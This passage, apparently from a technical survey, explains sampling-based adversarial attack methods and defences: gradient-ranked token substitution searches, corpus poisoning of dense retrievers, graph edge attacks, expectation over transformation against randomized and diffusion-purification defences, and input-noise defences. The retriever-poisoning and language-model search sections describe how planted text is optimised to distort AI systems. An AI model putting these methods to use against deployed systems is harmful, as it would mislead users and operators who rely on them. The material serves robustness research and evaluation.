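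## Sampling word and token substitutions

The tokens of a text come from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word pieces, and the smallest change an attacker can make is to replace one token with another. The attacker therefore can't choose a small sampling radius, and can't sample in mirrored pairs because a substitution has no opposite.

The one-substitution neighbourhood of a text is the set of all texts that differ from it in exactly one token. With $m$ positions and $V$ vocabulary entries, it has $m(V-1)$ members. For 20 positions and 32,000 entries, that is 639,980 texts, and at ten milliseconds per evaluation an attacker would need nearly two hours to check them all and choose a single change. If every position may change, there are far too many texts to check. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, count about $10^{135}$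 possible passages of 30 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,500.

Requiring substitutions to preserve the text's meaning greatly shrinks the neighbourhood. If the attacker may use only synonyms, and each of $W$ words has $T$ of them, there are $WT$ variants with one word changed and $(T+1)^W-1$ in total.

### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

The model's first layer turns each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, written $\nabla_i L$. If $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $x_{i\to v}$ is the text with $v$ placed at position $i$, then

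$$L(x_{i\to v})-L(x)\approx(e_v-e_{x_i})\cdot\nabla_i L .$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradients at every position, and a matrix multiplication then scores all 640,000 substitutions. HotFlip (2018) introduced this kind of ranking for text, and many later searches build on it.

The scores are rough. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, write that the formula assumes the loss is close to linear around the current text and the rest of the text stays fixed. They suspect that neither assumption holds in most cases. The second is harmless for one substitution at a time, since the other tokens don't change. The first is the main problem, because the formula leaves out a curvature term, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two embeddings and $H$ is the matrix of second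 derivatives. An attacker who estimates a gradient from random points can shrink $\sigma$ until curvature hardly matters, but the distance between two tokens is fixed. Picking the top scores from a very long list makes this worse, because they tend to belong to the substitutions that the approximation overestimates most.

Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking with the true effect of each substitution. The gradient's top choice was the best substitution 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. Those rates are far better than chance with a vocabulary of this size, but too low to rely on the gradient's choice without checking it.

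Most searches therefore use the gradient only to make a shortlist. In its general form, greedy coordinate search takes the $k$ highest-scoring tokens at each position, draws a random set $C$ of $B$ substitutions from that shortlist, evaluates the model on each of the resulting texts, and moves to the best:

$$x^{t+1}=\arg\max_{x'\in C}L(x').$$

Each step takes one backward pass and $B$ queries. The randomness is in which texts the attacker tests, not in the model's answers.

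### The odds of a good draw

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used such a search to study how language models respond to meaningless input. The search optimised 20 tokens for 1,000 steps, with 256 candidates per step. If the shortlist also has 256 tokens for each position, it holds $20\times256=5{,}120$ substitutions, and the attacker tests one in twenty of them at each step.

The chance of drawing the single best substitution is about 5%. But the chance of drawing at least one from the best share $q$ of the list is

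$$1-(1-q)^B ,$$

which for the top 1% comes to about 92%, and for the top 2% to more than 99%. On average, the best of the 256 draws ranks about 20th out of 5,120. Testing the whole list would use 20 times as many queries, so it pays only if the very best substitution gains more than 20 sampled steps in a row.

The result depends on the shortlist as well as the draw. The odds depend on $q$ and $B$ but not on the length of the list, so 256 uniform draws from the full neighbourhood of 640,000 would also include a substitution from its top 1% with probability 92%. But that top 1% contains 6,400 substitutions, and the best draw would rank about 2,500th on average.

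These odds make the search path random, but the loss usually rises. Two runs that start from the same text with different seeds make the same first substitution only about 3% of the time. Once their substitutions differ, they work from different texts with different gradients and are unlikely to reach the same text later. Both runs still raise the loss as long as a fair share of the shortlisted substitutions do. If 1% of the shortlist raises the loss, a step finds an improvement 92% of the time. If only five of the 5,120 substitutions do, a step finds one only 23% of the time. A search that always moves to the best candidate will then often lower the loss, while one that applies the accept-if-better rule keeps its current text and draws again.

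Choosing how many candidates to test per step is the same query budget problem as choosing the number of directions in a gradient estimate. Suppose, as a simple model, that the gains of the shortlisted substitutions follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The best of 16 draws then gains about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and the best of 256 about 2.8. Sixteen times the queries give only about 60% more progress per step, so early in the search it is better to test few candidates and take many steps, although each step also needs a backward pass, which limits how far this goes. Later, most substitutions set the attack back. If the centre of the distribution is 2.5 standard deviations below zero, the best of 16 draws usually makes things worse, while the best of 256 still gains about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Under this model, the number of candidates should grow as the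 search goes on.

### What to draw from

Su and colleagues fixed the number of candidates and varied how they chose them. They attacked dense retrievers, which are search systems that turn questions and documents into vectors and return the documents that best match a question. To measure how easily planted text could distort search results, they looked for one 30-token passage that a retriever would return for as many unrelated questions as possible. Every search ran for 2,000 steps with 150 candidates per step. The table shows the share of unseen questions for which the passage ranked in the top 20 among 10,000 documents, averaged over four runs on the Natural Questions dataset.

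| Retriever | Random tokens, one position | Top 150 by gradient, one position | Top 5 by gradient, all 30 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| DPR, several datasets | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The largest benefit comes from using the gradient at all. In one comparison, random sampling needed 900 candidates per step to match gradient ranking with 30. Spreading the candidates over all positions also makes sense, because the 150th-ranked token at a randomly chosen position is unlikely to beat the second-ranked token at a better one. When Su and colleagues pooled the candidates from all three methods at 400 points, the best one came from the spread-out set more than 85% of the time. However, the advantage in final results was large only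 on ANCE. On the fine-tuned Contriever, the five-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

The spread-out method tests the top five tokens at each position, without random sampling, and moves on to the sixth to tenth if none of them helps. Even so, on all five retrievers its success rates varied more between runs than those of the one-position gradient search. The runs probably differed in their starting passages, which alone can lead a greedy search to a quite different result.

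Su and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from 30 to 150 and found that more candidates generally gave better passages. They seem to have kept the number of steps the same, so the largest setting would have used five times as many queries as the smallest. The result doesn't show that 150 candidates work better than 30 for the same number of queries.

### Weighted positions and beams

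Another option is to sample some positions more often than others. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) does this in a search for changes that make test sentences harder to translate, because machine translation systems now score so well on standard tests that the tests barely distinguish them. The loss combines a grammar score with a model's prediction of how well a sentence will translate.

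Their search keeps a beam, meaning a set of several current texts instead of one. Each step works as follows for a beam of 50:

1. For each text, compute the gradient and shortlist the 200 most promising pairs of position and token.
2. Draw 64 substitutions per text. The chance of picking a position is proportional to the length of its gradient vector, and the token comes uniformly from that position's shortlist.
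3. Evaluate all the candidates, about 3,200 in total, and keep the best from the whole pool, whichever text they came from.
4. Add 15 candidates drawn at random from the rest, so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies of one text.

(The 15 join a full beam of 50 in the description but take 15 of its places in the pseudocode.) The search also does not change a position again for two steps. With uniform draws, 64 tries from a list of 200 would include any given pair 27% of the time, compared with 5% in the earlier example, so the search checks each text fairly thoroughly.

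The version with the strongest effect first searches for changes that make the text harder to translate, then runs a second search for fluency alone. It lowered the average translation quality score from 0.93 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking a language model to swap two words for harder ones gave 0.86. Replacing words at random with common ones lowered the score further than either, to about 0.75 based on figures in the paper's appendix. It is easy to make text hard to translate if the result can be nonsense, so the search is useful for making text harder at a given level of fluency. The results on fluency were mixed. The search optimised how predictable the text was to a language model, and by that measure the altered sentences were about as fluent as the originals, but human raters gave their grammar 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals.

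Kalikman and colleagues don't report how much the weighting by gradient length adds. An older benchmark suggests it may not be much. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked text classifiers with synonym substitutions, using the same permitted changes for every search. Some searches went through the words one at a time and picked the best synonym for each. For these, starting with the words with the largest gradients gave a median success rate only one percentage point higher than taking the words in random order, across 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source. In one case it did 14 points worse. The length of a gradient vector shows how sensitive the loss is to a position, but not whether any permitted token lies in a useful direction.

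The same benchmark compares these low-query searches with full evaluation, which is feasible here because synonym lists are short. The table gives success rates and average queries per successful attack for attacks that use synonyms from the WordNet database against BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative.

| Search | Yelp reviews | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
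| One word at a time, random order | 53.9%, 118 | 53.4%, 24 |
| One word at a time, largest gradient first | 53.7%, 94 | 53.4%, 24 |
| All substitutions, keep the best | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 |
| All substitutions, keep the best 4 | 65.9%, 5,033 | 64.6%, 170 |
| All substitutions, keep the best 8 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 |

Full evaluation gains up to ten points over the one-word-at-a-time searches. A beam of width eight adds four to six more, because it can recover when the best first substitution doesn't lead to a successful attack. Going through the words once takes a number of queries proportional to the number of words, $W$, while re-testing every word after each change takes up to $W^2$. The widest beam used 13 times as many queries as the gradient-ordered search on movie reviews and about 100 times as many on Yelp reviews, which are much longer.

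Yoo and colleagues also plotted success against the query budget, up to 20,000 queries on Yelp. On both kinds of review, the searches that use fewer queries succeeded more often at small budgets, but beam search overtook them at larger ones. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and replacing one word at a time for much longer texts when queries are limited.

### Random blocks of edges in graphs

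Discrete neighbourhoods can be far larger than those of short texts. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers, partly from the edges between them, such as citations. The attacker may add or remove a limited number of edges. A citation graph with 169,000 nodes has about 14 billion pairs of nodes, and the attacker could add or remove an edge between any pair. Even with white-box access, an ordinary graphics card doesn't have enough memory to hold a gradient for every pair.

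Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this by sampling which pairs to consider. Their attack draws a random block of $b$ pairs and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that edge. It takes gradient steps on these weights alone to raise the loss, then scales them back to keep the expected number of flips within the limit. The attack replaces pairs whose weight falls to zero with new random pairs. If fewer than half have reached zero, it replaces the half with the lowest weights. After a set number of steps, the attack stops resampling, fine-tunes the remaining weights, and draws the actual flips from them.

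The block search keeps every pair that still looks promising and uses new draws only to replace the others, unlike the greedy coordinate search used for text, which discards all but one of its candidates at every step, including good ones.

The attack samples only a small fraction of the neighbourhood. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes a run on a graph of 169,000 nodes with a block of 1 million edges and 200 steps of resampling. Even if the attack had replaced the entire block at every step, it would have covered only about 1.4% of all node pairs. As with tokens, though, the attacker only needs to find enough good edges, which need not be the best.

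Sampling did not weaken the attack on a small graph, where the full gradient fits in memory. Geisler and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of the edges in a citation graph of 2,800 papers. The attack with the full gradient lowered a standard model's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and the block version lowered it to 64.5%. Block size made little difference over a wide range.

Block size mattered more on larger graphs. Geisler and colleagues compared attacks while holding block size times the number of steps constant, and concluded that taking more steps can strengthen the attack because the search keeps the harmful edges it has already found. This is the closest parallel to trading samples against steps in a gradient estimate. *EvA* (2025) found that the block attack could still be improved on large graphs, where memory limited the block size. The attack became significantly stronger when it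 divided the target nodes into groups and attacked them one after another, giving each group a share of the edge limit. An accuracy figure from a single run with one block size may therefore overstate how robust a model is on a large graph.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, adapted the method to test and harden models that detect money laundering. Each edge is a payment between two accounts, and the attacker may redirect a payment to a different recipient. With $m$ payments and $n$ accounts there are roughly $mn$ possible changes, so the search samples a block of payments and, for each one, a small set of possible recipients. A change can enter the search only if both the payment and its new recipient are sampled. The block must contain at least as many payments as the attacker may redirect, or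 the search cannot use its full allowance. The optimised changes lowered detection performance much more than the baselines that don't learn from the model, and training on these changes made the detectors more robust to the same kind of attack.

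## Averaging true gradients over sampled points and random models

An attacker with white-box access can compute the exact gradient of the loss at the input, but if the loss is jagged, that gradient may be a poor guide to where the loss rises a short distance away. If the model makes random choices while it classifies, the gradient also applies only to the choices made on that run. The attacker can address the first problem by averaging gradients computed at random points near the input, and the second by averaging gradients over several runs with different random choices.

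### Smoothing a jagged loss

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, call the average over nearby points a sampled nonlocal gradient:

$$\bar g(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(x+\xi_i),$$

where each $\xi_i$ is random noise whose size depends on the sampling radius $\sigma$. As $N$ grows, this approaches the gradient of a locally averaged loss, just as the NES estimate does. But each sample is now a true gradient, so on a linear loss a single one is exact. The error depends on how much the gradient varies between nearby points.

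Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 1 along some direction but has a ripple of amplitude 0.01 and wavelength 0.01. The ripple hardly changes the loss, but its slope varies between −6.3 and 6.3, so the gradient along that direction has the wrong sign at about 45% of points. If the attacker averages the gradient over 100 random points spread across many wavelengths, the ripple's typical contribution falls from 4.4 to 0.44, less than half the underlying slope.

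When Schwinn and colleagues used this average in projected gradient ascent on MNIST, the success rate rose until $N$ reached about 500. With $N = 500$, each step takes 500 forward and backward passes, which they consider infeasible in practice.

### Reusing old gradients

Their dynamic version computes only one new gradient per step, at a noisy copy of the current image, and keeps the old ones:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\left(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\sum_{i=1}^{t}w_i\,\nabla L(x_i+\xi_i)\right).$$

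The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the old sample lies within $\sigma$ of the current image in $\ell_\infty$ distance, and $e^{-10r}$ if it lies at a greater distance $r$. This rule discounts gradients by distance, not by age as ordinary momentum does. Equal weights made the attack weak. The attack also adjusts $\sigma$ separately for each image as it runs.

A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary ascent, but the attack has to store its history. Over 400 steps, that history takes about 5 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image and would take more than 400 megabytes for an Inception-v3 image.

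The table shows accuracy under attack for some of the tested models. Both gradient attacks had 2,000 model evaluations per image, while SPSA had about 400 times as many.

| Model | Projected ascent | With reused gradients | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single-step adversarial training | 88.8% | 85.0% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, multi-step adversarial training | 92.4% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step adversarial training | 43.4% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
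| CIFAR-10, multi-step adversarial training | 48.4% | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, restricted hidden layers | 27.1% | 0.0% | 42.1% |

Schwinn and colleagues report improvements of 0.9 to 27.1 percentage points. The 27.1-point gain was on the last model in their table, which showed signs of gradient masking and which another gradient attack also reduced to 0% accuracy. On the other eight models, the gain over projected ascent was between 1.3 and 6.4 points. The new attack matched ordinary ascent's success rate in 74% of the running time.

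The gain depended on the shape of the loss surface. On one CIFAR-10 model with a spiky surface, reusing gradients raised the success rate by 21.4 points, and the attack kept a large sampling radius. On a model with a smoother surface, the gain was 0.2 points and the radius shrank towards zero. Reuse alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because Nesterov momentum also uses past gradients but beat ordinary ascent on only three of the nine models.

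### Examples that fool other models

Averaging helps more when the attacker wants an adversarial example to transfer, meaning that it fools a target model despite being optimised only on a surrogate. The usual explanation is that the loss surfaces of models trained for the same task share broad features but differ in fine detail. A narrow peak may exist only on the surrogate, while a broad one is more likely to overlap with a region of high loss on the target. Averaged gradients favour broad peaks, for the reason given earlier for random sampling.

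Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compared three ways of choosing the sampled points. Let $p_i$ be a vector of uniform random values between $-\zeta$ and $\zeta$, and let $g_i$ be the surrogate's gradient at the $i$-th point:

- Uniform sampling uses $x+p_i$.
- Momentum-guided sampling uses $x+|p_i|\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_1+\dots+g_{i-1})$.
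- Gradient-guided sampling uses $x+|p_i|\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{i-1})$.

In each case, the attack averages 20 gradients, adds the result to a momentum term and takes a sign step. It repeats this ten times with $\epsilon=16/255$ and $\zeta=2\epsilon$. Many of the sampled points lie outside the permitted neighbourhood, which is harmless because the attacker uses them only to compute gradients on the surrogate.

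The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet-type images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The first row shows the same kind of momentum attack without sampling.

| Sampling | ResNet-50 | Average of eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Uniform | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Momentum-guided | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Gradient-guided | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Uniform sampling more than doubles the transfer rate but slightly weakens the attack on the surrogate. Gradient-guided sampling takes samples ahead of the current point, moving each pixel by an average of $\epsilon$ in the direction that last raised the loss. Momentum-guided sampling also samples ahead, but the sum of past gradients soon settles, so later samples all lie in nearly the same direction and add little new information. Niu and colleagues support this explanation with measurements showing that the later gradients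 become very similar to the average.

Sampling slowed the attack on ResNet-50 from 43.5 images per second to 4.9 for the gradient-guided version. Most of the benefit came from the first 15 samples per step. Transfer to ordinary models peaked at a radius of $\zeta=2\epsilon$, while transfer to adversarially trained models kept improving up to about $3.5\epsilon$.

Targeted attacks still rarely transfer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Niu and colleagues report an average targeted success rate of 17.7%, but this falls to 8.5% without ResNet-50 itself (90.7%), leaving eight other models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a rival sampling method did slightly better than theirs in untargeted attacks (70.4% versus 69.6%). Examples made on three surrogates together did affect commercial systems, reducing the share of images recognised by five 2024 multimodal models from 79% to 48%.

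*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws each point around the previous sample instead of around the current image. The samples therefore form a random walk, and their spread around the image after $k$ draws is $\sqrt k$ times that of a single draw. The attack also replaces the sign function with one that keeps some of the difference between large and small slopes. Together, the two changes raised the rate at which adversarial images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 from 44.3% to 82.0%.

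### Random choices inside the model

Some defences randomise the model on purpose. One of them resizes each image by a random amount and adds random padding before classifying it, so that an attacker doesn't know which version of the model will process the image. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's random choices. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018, raises the average loss over those choices:

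$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(x',\theta)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon .$$

The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the model several times:

```
eot_attack(L, x, α, T, N):
    x' ← x
    repeat T times:
        g ← 0
        repeat N times:
            θ ← fresh random choices
            g ← g + ∇L(x', θ)/N
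        x' ← project(x' + α·sign(g))
    return x'
```

The designers of the resizing defence tested it with an attack on 21 fixed combinations of size and padding. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet with $\epsilon=2/255$, the model kept 36% accuracy. Drawing a new combination for every gradient step cut accuracy to about 1%. An image optimised against 21 fixed combinations can overfit to them, but when the combination keeps changing, changes to the image that work on only one combination tend to cancel out. One draw per step was therefore enough for the attack to succeed, just as rough gradient estimates can be.

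A model may also average its outputs over several random draws before it answers. The attacker can then average the losses or compute the loss of the averaged output, and these differ for cross-entropy. If one draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, averaging the losses puts nine times as much weight on changing the second probability, although that draw is already wrong. Computing the loss of the averaged output weights both equally, which matches how the model computes its answer.

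### Samples for the attack and for the prediction

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) examined how many draws each side needs. The attacker computes a change $\delta$ from one set of draws, and the model classifies the result with another. Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over a wrong class in the model that makes the prediction, and let $g$ be the gradient along which that lead shrinks fastest. If the class scores are linear, the attack fails exactly when

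$$m>\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos(g,\delta)$$

for every wrong class.

More attack draws bring $\delta$ closer to the average gradient, but the gradient at prediction time still varies. As a simple model, suppose each draw's gradient is a shared part plus an independent random part whose mean squared length is $r$ times that of the shared part. If the attacker averages $S$ draws and the model predicts with one, then

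$$\cos(g,\delta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/S)(1+r)}} .$$

With $r=3$, the cosine is 0.25 for one attack draw, 0.44 for ten and 0.5 for infinitely many. The attacker can't raise it above 0.5 without knowing the model's random choices.

Däubener and Fischer found that accuracy under single-step attacks fell as the attack used more random draws of the model, but the point where it levelled off varied. For one network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, using more than five draws made little difference. For a network with random weights, accuracy kept falling noticeably until about 100 draws. An attack with 100 steps needs fewer draws per step, because even one draw per step exposes it to 100 versions of the model.

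More draws at prediction time align $g$ better with $\delta$ but also shorten $g$, because the random parts cancel. On average, $\|g\|\cos(g,\delta)$ stays the same. In the dropout network, going from 1 to 100 prediction draws raised accuracy under attack only from 42.6% to 42.8%. In the most variable network, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 48.0%, but accuracy on clean images rose more, from 79.2% to 85.7%, so the increase under attack probably reflects better predictions in general.

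### Diffusion-based purification

Purification defences try to remove the attacker's change before classification. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so a gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next.

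In DiffPure's own tests, robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell as the number of gradient samples per step rose, then levelled off at five. Accuracy also fell with more samples in other evaluations on CIFAR-10. The table combines results from *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021), which tested an earlier defence of this kind, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

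| Evaluation | Defence | One sample per step | More samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* | Score-based purification | 76.5% | 67.6% (50 samples) |
| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | 69.0% | 56.0% (10 samples) |
| Liu and colleagues | GDMP | 53.1% | 41.0% (10 samples) |
| Liu and colleagues | DDPM version of DiffPure | 60.3% | 47.3% (10 samples) |
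| Liu and colleagues | DDIM version of DiffPure | 54.6% | 42.2% (10 samples) |

In the 2021 test, ten samples were enough to produce about three-quarters of the drop. Liu and colleagues kept the number of steps at 20, so the attacks with ten samples computed ten times as many gradients. Using the same computation for more steps instead might have produced some of the extra strength.

Averaging reduces the noise in a gradient but can't correct a systematic error. Backpropagating through a long diffusion process takes a lot of memory, so evaluators often approximate the gradient. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, but only 46.8% when the attack backpropagated through a simplified version of the process. Both attacks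 averaged over random draws, so the better gradient made a difference of nearly 28 points. The 2021 results in the table used a cruder approximation, which computes the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged, so they may still overstate that defence's robustness.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested how much of the remaining robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from randomness by using the same random noise during the attack and the final classification. Accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary projected ascent, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with the noise fixed. In a similar experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the DDIM version, which draws noise only at the start, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. The DDPM version, which also draws noise while cleaning the image, stayed fairly robust until the attacker knew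 both sets.

Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack because it is optimised against an average of many random models and is then used against a single one. Attacks optimised for two different noise settings had a correlation of 0.08. The EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for a given setting. If each attack consists of a shared part and an unrelated part, even a perfect average would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.29, with each attack.

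They call the 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, but part of the gap is real protection against an attacker who can't predict the noise. That attacker can't tailor a change to the next random draw, however good the gradients are. The 23.7% figure applies if the attacker can learn or control the random seed.

Evaluations in 2026 still vary widely in how many samples they use. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps with 20 samples each, or 4,000 gradients through the purifier per image. It cites findings that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences. *TARO* (2026) includes a test with 50 steps and 15 samples. For audio, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses only 20 steps and 8 samples because every sample requires a full run of the defence.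 Computation is a real obstacle, as one successful attack on diffusion purification in *Keep It Real* (2025) took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

The final check needs repeated draws too. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that judging each adversarial example by a single purification gives high-variance results, so it generates the examples once and purifies each one many times. For one defence, this validation took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. When applied to examples from an earlier attack, the same check gave substantially higher robust accuracy than first reported. This could happen if an attack stops at the first wrong answer, because a model that errs on 5% of draws regardless of the attacker's progress has a 92% chance of giving at least one wrong answer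 in 50 checks.

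## Defences that add randomness to the answers

A query attack uses small differences between a model's answers at nearby points. A service's operator can obscure those differences by making small random changes to each answer, without retraining the model. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a simple version in which the service adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to every input before passing it to the model. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested the same defence, which takes one line of code to implement.

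### Large noise on a small difference

Under this defence, a one-sided finite difference becomes

$$\frac{L(x+\sigma u+\nu v_1)-L(x+\nu v_2)}{\sigma},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are standard normal vectors that the attacker doesn't know. (Qin and colleagues write $\mu$ for the attacker's radius $\sigma$.) If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, this equals

$$g\cdot u+\frac{\nu}{\sigma}\,g\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

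The first term is the slope the attacker wants, with a typical size of $\|g\|$. The second is an error with a typical size of $\sqrt2\,(\nu/\sigma)\|g\|$. Attackers use a small radius to reduce the effect of curvature on the estimate, but dividing by that radius magnifies the defender's noise. With $\nu=0.02$ and $\sigma=0.001$, the error is typically about 28 times as large as the slope.

The error averages to zero over many directions, so a patient attacker can outlast it. When $n$ is far below $d$, the noise divides the squared cosine similarity by $1+2\nu^2/\sigma^2$, and the attacker needs that many times as many directions to make up for it. (Mirrored pairs measure twice the difference, which replaces the 2 with $\tfrac12$.)

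In a random search, the noise makes the attacker accept bad changes and reject good ones. For a Gaussian change on a linear loss, the probability of a wrong decision is $\frac1\pi\arctan(\sqrt2\,\nu/\sigma)$, which approaches 1/2 as the noise grows.

| $\nu/\sigma$ | Directions needed, compared with no defence | Wrong accept-or-reject decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 times | 4% |
| 1 | 3 times | 30% |
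| 5 | 51 times | 46% |
| 20 | 801 times | 49% |

Qin and colleagues prove a bound for losses that need not be linear. Let $h$ be the true change in the loss and $L_0$ the steepest slope the loss can have. Then

$$P(\text{wrong decision})\le\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}.$$

The noise moves each of the two test points by about $\nu\sqrt d$ on average, so it changes the measured difference by at most about $2L_0\nu\sqrt d$ on average. A decision is wrong only if this error exceeds $|h|$, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a wrong decision.

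This is an upper bound, so it limits how much the noise can harm the attacker. Fu and colleagues object that a defender needs a lower bound. The upper bound is also too loose to be informative. A random Gaussian change has an $|h|$ of around $L_0\sigma$ at most, which makes the bound about $2\sqrt d\,\nu/\sigma$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\nu=\sigma$, this bound on a probability is about 111, although no probability can exceed 1.

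The measured effect is nevertheless large. Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and 20,000 queries per image. Noise of size 0.01 cut the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 99.6% to 8.4% with this noise, and to 32.4% with noise of size 0.001. HopSkipJump is especially sensitive to noise because its default sampling radius is far smaller than either noise level.

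The noise is less effective against an attacker who already has a good direction. With noise of 0.01, an attack guided by surrogate gradients still succeeded on 61.2% of images. Byun and colleagues recommend adding adversarial training, which reduced the success rate to 42.4%, a figure that includes images the model got wrong before any attack.

### What repeated queries buy

An attacker who knows about the noise can query each point $M$ times and average the answers, which is the query version of expectation over transformation. Qin and colleagues tested this with $\nu=0.02$ and a radius of 0.001 for NES. The table shows the share of images on which each attack failed.

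| Attack and budget | $M=1$ | $M=5$ | $M=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10, $10{,}000\times M$ queries | 48.4% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| NES, CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES, ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

In the first row, successful attacks took 1,448 queries on average without averaging ($M=1$) and 5,763 with $M=10$. But Qin and colleagues allowed the attack with $M=10$ up to 100,000 queries and did not give the attack with $M=1$ the same budget. The fall in failures may therefore come from the extra queries rather than the averaging.

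NES gains little from repeats because it already averages over directions. On a linear loss with a fixed number of queries, the squared cosine of the whole path is proportional to $1/(M+2\nu^2/\sigma^2)$. At these settings, going from $M=1$ to $M=10$ changes the denominator from 801 to 810, so repeating a query helps almost as much as querying a new direction. With repeats, the attack takes fewer but more accurate steps. If the step length stays the same, this slows early progress and improves the final result, which would explain why repeats helped slightly on small CIFAR-10 images and hurt slightly on ImageNet, where the query budget runs out sooner.

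Square Attack must accept or reject each proposal, and a mistake can persist. It compares later proposals with the best loss seen so far, so one lucky reading can block real improvements for the rest of the search. Repeating each query and averaging the answers makes such readings rarer, and it is also effective because the proposals are large. In these tests the squares initially covered 10% of the image, so on a 299 × 299 picture the change was about as long as the defender's noise. On a linear loss with unrelated slopes, averaging ten answers would cut wrong decisions from about 29% to 12%. For NES test points, which are much closer together, it would cut them only from 49% to 46%.

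Square Attack also had room for the repeats within the limit of 10,000 queries. Its successful runs used a mean of 93 queries without averaging and 328 with $M=10$, compared with 2,533 and 5,658 for NES.

Byun and colleagues report a similar comparison for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.01. The attacker takes a majority vote over repeated labels. Without the defence, the success rate was 89.2% after 10,000 queries.

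| Total queries | No repeats | 5 per point | 10 per point | 20 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

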